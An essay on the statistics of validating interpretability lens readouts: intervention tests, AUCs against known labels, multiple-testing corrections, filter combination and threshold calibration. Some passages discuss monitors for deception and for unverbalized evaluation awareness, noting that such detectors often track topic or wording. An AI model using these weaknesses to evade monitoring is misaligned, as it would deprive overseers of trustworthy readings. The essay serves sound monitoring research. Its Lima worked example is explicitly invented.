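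Swaps fail for some concepts because the lens has a poor direction for them. The team swapped one item for another across 16 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country. Swaps between countries gave the predicted answer in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Failures were most common where the original word's direction was weak in the activation. This follows from the swap formula, in which a small c_s − c_t makes a small edit. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the number of successes across all trials from 76 to 101 out of 192.

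How much a failure should count therefore depends on how often the test succeeds on content known to be real. If real intermediate concepts pass a swap 70 per cent of the time, as on Sonnet 4.5's two-step questions, and spurious tokens almost never do, then a failure multiplies the odds that a readout is real by about 0.3, so odds of three to one in favour become roughly even. For number words, where real content failed every time at normal strength, a failure is almost no evidence against a readout. We can find out which case applies by running the same edit on a few known concepts of the same type, at the same layers.

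### Accuracy against known labels

Interventions can confirm one readout at a time. Anyone who uses a lens to monitor a model also needs to know how often the lens's readouts are right over thousands of transcripts. Measuring this requires cases where the hidden state is known. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

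A reader of Nanda's review posted one such test, with the analysis planned in advance. It used a public Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model that sometimes followed hints in the prompt without acknowledging it. The lens detected these cases with an AUC of 0.746 on new data. A baseline that used only the words in the transcript, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored 0.690. The lens's lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that decoding activations is better than counting words.

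The same test included a null, in which the reader scored versions of the prompts without hints, using the labels of their hinted twins. With no hint to follow, a good detector should get 0.5. The lens got 0.591, which the reader describes as chance. But the interval, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5, so the lens was probably picking up something about the questions themselves, such as their difficulty. Some of the 0.746 probably has the same source. More encouragingly, the lens kept part of its signal, at 0.620, after the reader removed the model's written reasoning.

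*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* put readouts of evaluation awareness to a harder test. It trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol labels each prompt. The symbol appeared less than 1 per cent of the time when the system prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, which suggests that it tracks the model's belief. The study then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason, using tools built on the original model. The Jacobian-lens score was the total probability of evaluation-related words, taken from either Anthropic's short list or a longer one.

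| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic's words | Lens, longer list | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

(An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.)

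The choice of words moved the lens from near chance to the best of the four, which is a large effect for something the user has to decide. The longer list's score of 0.717 is probably a little optimistic, because it was the best of 22 lens scores. One reason for the gap may be that the trained model mostly responded to signs of a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, and an exam question need not activate anything related to "fictional" in a model.

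A text-only baseline using just the first word of each BBH prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the tools in the table. A method can therefore look successful on such data by detecting the wording. A method's failure is also hard to interpret here, because the model may recognise some evaluations only once it has started to reason, after the study took its main readings.

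A lens score meant to detect deception can also track the subject of a conversation instead. *A topic detector not a lie detector* examined a score meant to show when a model was concealing something on subjects covered by its guidelines, such as Taiwan. Prompts about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89 per cent of the signal. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to believe the compliant answer, so that it would have nothing to conceal. They predicted that the score would fall, but it rose to 130 per cent of its original level on prompts related to the guidelines.

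Anthropic's own figure for evaluation awareness is higher, an AUC of 0.853, but its labels came from another decoder. Gurnee and colleagues compared their two-word score with the labels that natural language autoencoders gave to transcripts of Opus 4.6. This agreement is some evidence for both tools, but they could share an error, and neither tool's output is known to be correct.

Even a detector with a good AUC is hard to use when the events it detects are rare. The autoencoders flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. At an AUC of 0.853, a threshold that caught two thirds of those would also flag roughly 15 per cent of the rest. Only about 130 of the 14,000 alarms would be correct, which is fewer than one in a hundred.

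## A worked assessment, from raw readout to verdict

When the events we are looking for are rare, most alarms are false. This also applies to reading a plot of readouts by eye, because the plot holds thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant, and the reader stops at whichever one looks striking. The assessment therefore starts with how many chances there were for a striking token to appear.

### The search problem

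Suppose we decode 100 positions of a transcript at 25 layers and keep the top ten tokens each time. That gives 25,000 slots. We then look through them for any of 30 words that would suggest, say, deception. If all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to fill a slot, the expected number of hits would be:

25,000 × 30 / 128,000 = 5.9

So an ordinary transcript would produce about six "deceptive" readouts by chance. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, these readouts would tend to appear in consecutive layers, which makes them look more convincing than six isolated ones.

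Real readouts are not uniform, and the true number is probably higher. In Ni and Zou's data, unrelated words of the right type turned up at least 25 times as often as uniform chance predicts. At that rate, the 30-word list would score nearly 150 hits. A word count therefore needs a baseline from the same model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares its count of falsity words with the count when the prompt contains no fact. The unmodified model scored well above that baseline on false facts.

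A large search is fine for generating ideas, but whatever it finds is still a hypothesis. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda suggests giving a language model the top ten tokens from every layer and position, and suspects that this would have been enough for it to detect a prompt injection in one of Anthropic's examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

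Correcting for the whole search afterwards would take about half a million null runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests, so with 25,000 slots the p-value could be at most 0.000002. If we use the first transcript only to choose three words, and then test those three on new prompts, the threshold is 0.05/3 and 59 null runs are enough.

New prompts also correct for selection bias. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that effects selected as discoveries tend to be overestimated, even after a correction for multiple tests. A word we noticed because it ranked first will probably rank lower on new prompts.

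The same review distinguishes limiting the chance of even one false positive from limiting the expected share of false positives among the flagged readouts. Bonferroni and the less conservative Holm method limit the chance of any false positive, which suits a paper that rests on a single readout. Limiting the expected share suits a monitor that flags hundreds of readouts and can tolerate some errors. The usual procedure for this, Benjamini–Hochberg, works when the tests are independent or positively related. Tests on neighbouring layers probably meet that condition, but if they don't, a stricter version works under any dependence.

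### Three candidates

This example and all its numbers are invented. In a transcript, the model is asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, and it answers "sol". We scan the Jacobian-lens readouts and note three words that appear just before the answer: "Peru", "Garland" and "vah".

We now fix the words, the position and, for each word, the layer where we saw it plus one sampled layer on either side. We write ten new versions of the Lima question and 100 matched questions about the currencies of other countries. A word scores a hit if it reaches the top ten at any of its three layers.

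| Check | "Peru" | "Garland" | "vah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and rank when first seen | 54, third | 21, first | 29, first |
| Length of activation, relative to the layer's median | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rank after zeroing outlier dimensions | 2 | 3,100 | 6 |
| Null readouts with entropy at least as low | 40% | 55% | 1% |
| Hits on new Lima questions | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Hits on questions about other countries | 4 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
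| Consecutive layers in the top ten | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| In the top ten at the output | No | No | No |
| Fall in the probability of "sol" after ablation, beyond that for a control word | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Verdict | Intermediate concept | Background | No evidence of content |

We start with the checks that can rule out a position. None of the three activations has an unusually large norm, so we have no reason to suspect an attention sink. "Garland" disappears from the readout when we zero the outlier dimensions, so it probably came from them.

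Relying on the entropy check would have misled us. "Vah" comes from one of the most sharply peaked readouts in the plot, with entropy in the lowest 1 per cent of the null distribution, but about 25 of the plot's 2,500 readouts should be that peaked by chance. "Peru" comes from a fairly flat readout, so a strict entropy filter would have discarded the only real candidate.

"Garland" appears on every Lima question, but also on 95 per cent of the others, and a word that common would appear on all ten Lima questions by chance about 60 per cent of the time. A word with the base rate of "vah" would appear at least once in ten questions about 26 per cent of the time. "Peru" has a base rate of 4 per cent, so nine hits would be practically impossible by chance.

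That last calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because ten wordings of one question are not ten independent observations. If the lens favoured "Peru" whenever the prompt mentioned Lima, all ten would share the error. A better test would also use other capitals, checking that "Japan" appears for Tokyo and "Kenya" for Nairobi.

Persistence helps little here because "Garland" has the longest run, as background words often do. Late survival doesn't help at all, since all three words are gone by the output. We leave the ablation until last because it takes the most work and we really need it only for "Peru". The ablation shows that the model uses what we found with the lens, though a successful swap would be stronger evidence.

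The verdicts differ in strength. "Peru" is an intermediate concept that affects the answer. "Garland" reflects nothing specific to this question, though the model may still represent it on all questions of this kind, as the model with a hidden aim did with "reward" and "bias". "Vah" may be noise, or it may be a fragment of a word that mattered in the first transcript and not in the new ones. We can't tell which, so there is nothing to report.

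### Combining filters

Suppose 10 per cent of candidates are real, and a filter passes 80 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the artifacts. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes 80 of the 100 real ones and 45 of the 900 artifacts. Its precision, the share of passing candidates that are real, is 80/125, or 64 per cent.

A second filter with the same pass rates would leave 64 real candidates and about two artifacts if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, raising precision to 97 per cent. But if it passed exactly the same candidates as the first, precision would stay at 64 per cent, even though the candidates would seem better confirmed.

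Most pairs of filters are neither fully independent nor fully redundant. The benefit of adding a second filter depends on how many of the artifacts that passed the first one it rejects. If it passes half of them instead of 5 per cent, while still passing 80 per cent of the real candidates, precision reaches only 74 per cent. We can measure this by running both filters on null readouts and counting how many pass both. If the filters are independent, about one in 400 should pass (5 per cent of 5 per cent).

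Some of the tests predictably overlap. Entropy, top probability and margin all respond to the spread of the logits, so passing all three is little more evidence than passing one. A constant background component can pass both persistence tests and, for common words, the late-survival test too. Agreement between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both decode through W_U.

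Quite different tools can share a weakness. According to Nanda's review, natural language autoencoders should correlate with the Jacobian lens because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. Agreement between them therefore raises the odds that a readout is right, but by less than the second tool's accuracy would suggest.

Every filter also removes real content. Two independent filters that each keep 80 per cent of it together keep 64 per cent, and five keep 33 per cent. In the Lima example, "Peru" failed the checks on entropy and late survival, so requiring a candidate to pass every check would have eliminated it. It is better to use two or three filters that suit the kind of content we are looking for and that fail for different reasons, such as a matched-prompt comparison followed by a causal test.

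The share of candidates that are real before filtering matters as much as the filters. If only 1 per cent are real, precision is 14 per cent after the first filter and 72 per cent after two independent filters. That share is much lower for an auditor who scans everything than for one who tests a word suggested by the model's behaviour.

### Calibrating thresholds

We assumed the pass rates of 80 and 5 per cent. To measure the actual rates, we need prompts where we know the intermediate concept and readouts where we know it is absent.

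The six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues released, which they used to compare lenses, are a good starting point for the first group. Their measure counts a hit at any layer, so anyone setting a threshold for layer 50 has to record the rank at each layer separately. The questions also have to suit the model. Nanda's review warns that multi-step questions should be ones the model can answer without written reasoning. If a small model doesn't know which country has Lima as its capital, the absence of "Peru" from the readout can't be used to judge the lens.

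For the null, we can decode the same prompts and look for a word of the same type that doesn't belong, such as "Chile". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we get these results:

| Cut-off | Known concept found | Wrong word of the same type found | Precision if 10% of candidates are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| Top 10 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Top 25 | 88% | 12% | 45% |

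Which row to use depends on the purpose. An investigator who can check each lead by hand might accept the top 25, but someone publishing a claim about a single word should use the top 3.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of null data. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, sets its threshold on 80,000 human-written documents and uses only false-positive rates that would give at least 25 expected false positives in that sample. Under the same rule, setting a lens's threshold at a 1 per cent false-positive rate would take 2,500 null readouts at each layer. With 1,000, there would be only about ten false positives, and the true rate could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 per cent.

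*IdeaLens* also reports its actual false-positive rate on each new collection of documents, because a threshold set on one kind of text may not work on another. Lens thresholds also need to be checked on each new collection.

The prompts used for calibration should not reappear in the test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* studied whether Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, distinguishes risky requests from safe ones internally. It set a minimum size for a difference to count, using 18 of the 124 prompt pairs it later classified. The study acknowledges that this makes its labels partly circular, although the underlying scores are not affected. It handled multiple tests more carefully. Four of the 12 risk categories showed a difference at p < 0.05, and the study treats only the two that survived the Holm correction as established.

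A threshold set for one score can't be reused for another, even with the same lens. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank in the Jacobian-lens readout with its coefficient when the activation is rebuilt from a few lens directions. The two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.24, and the coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9 per cent of activations. "Present in the lens" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

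### How a cut-off changed four verdicts

The Minerva study also shows that a verdict can depend on a few places in a ranking. For each of 25 facts, it used five prompts that contained the same falsehood in different forms. One was a question about the population of London, the capital of France. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. For each of these, the study checked whether the true word ("Paris" in the London example) reached the top ten of a lens readout between 61 and 94 per cent of the way through the model. If it did, the study concluded that the model represented the truth but suppressed it.

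The verdict was that the model "knew" the answer in 25 of the 29 cases with the Jacobian lens, and in 21 with the logit lens. In the four cases where the verdicts differed, the true word ranked eighth or ninth with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. With a cut-off of 25, the word would have counted as found with both lenses in all four. The verdicts therefore differed because of a gap of about ten places in a vocabulary of 51,200.

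All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but the p-value is 0.125, so this doesn't establish that the Jacobian lens is better at this depth. The results are less consistent at other depths. In the first 35 per cent of the model, the lenses disagreed on ten prompts, six in favour of the Jacobian lens and four in favour of the logit lens, which looks more like noise than an advantage.

The study tested other cut-offs with the Jacobian lens and found the true word in five cases at rank 1, 20 at rank 5, and 25 at both rank 10 and rank 25. It concludes that its findings hold for any cut-off from 5 to 25. That is fair for the broad result, but raising the cut-off from 5 to 10 increases the number of cases by a quarter.

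More seriously, the study gives no false-positive rate for either lens. Finding more true words is an advantage only if the lens doesn't also find more wrong ones, which could have been checked by counting how often "Madrid" or "Rome" appeared on the same prompts. Finding "Paris" also doesn't show that the model had detected the error, since a prompt that mentions the capital of France might produce "Paris" anyway. A matched prompt that mentions France's capital without the falsehood would help to distinguish these two explanations.

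The causal results are better evidence that the choice of lens hardly mattered. When the study ablated the direction for the false word, an automatic check found the true word in the new answer in 13 of the 25 cases with the Jacobian lens's direction and 12 with the logit lens's, even though the verdicts had differed.

### Layer patterns do not transfer

Calibrating on one model and reusing the layers and thresholds on others would save a lot of work. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a method that depends on this kind of transfer. DoLa uses the logit lens to compare each answer's probability at the final layer with its probability at an earlier one, and favours answers that have gained the most. It assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. The original DoLa work reported results only for the first generation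 of Llama models.

The team tried DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23 to 26. Of the other eight models, accuracy did not change for five and fell for three, even though the team chose the best settings for each.

Their explanation comes from plotting the logit-lens probabilities of correct and incorrect answers at every layer. In many of the models, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Layers before the rise therefore contain little that would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A sharp rise in a token's probability may only mark the depth at which the logit lens begins to decode the model's candidates, so it is not a sign that the token is correct.

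These were possible outputs rather than intermediate concepts, and DoLa is meant to improve answers, not to test for spurious readouts. But the plots are ordinary logit-lens readings, and they differ enough between model families that a rule about which layers to trust has to be rechecked on each model. Interventions need the same check, because results varied widely when Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested two methods of inserting vectors into a model's activations on up to 36 models. A failed causal test on a new model may therefore mean only that the layer or the strength was wrong.

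### What to report with a readout

A reader can judge a published readout only if the publication includes enough to repeat the assessment. Most of the following takes a line or two:

- The model, the lens and how the lens was built. For a Jacobian lens, this means the layer where the derivatives end, the number and length of the prompts, the positions left out, and whether the matrix is a mean or a median. These vary a lot in practice: the Minerva lens used 100 sequences, and Nanda's team used 25 for Qwen3.6-27B.
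- The size of the search, in layers, positions and tokens per readout, and whether anyone chose the word before looking.
- The full word list, if there is one, since the choice of words can matter as much as it did in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.
- The score, the cut-off, and the result at one stricter and one looser cut-off.
- The hit rate on a null, with a description of the null and the number of runs.
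- The hit rate on known concepts of the same type in the same model, so that readers know how much a missing word means.
- The number of different tokens that came top across all the prompts. A very low number can expose a lens that returns only filler, as it did in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.
- A margin of error based on independent cases. The Minerva study compares facts rather than prompts for this reason, since each fact appears in five of its prompts.
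- The readouts that didn't fit, or at least the complete plot for any example chosen because it was clear.
- The exact claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state whether a finding is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. "The lens ranks 'Peru' third at layer 54" is a description. "The model uses a representation of Peru to name the currency" is a causal claim, and it needs the ablation or the swap as well.
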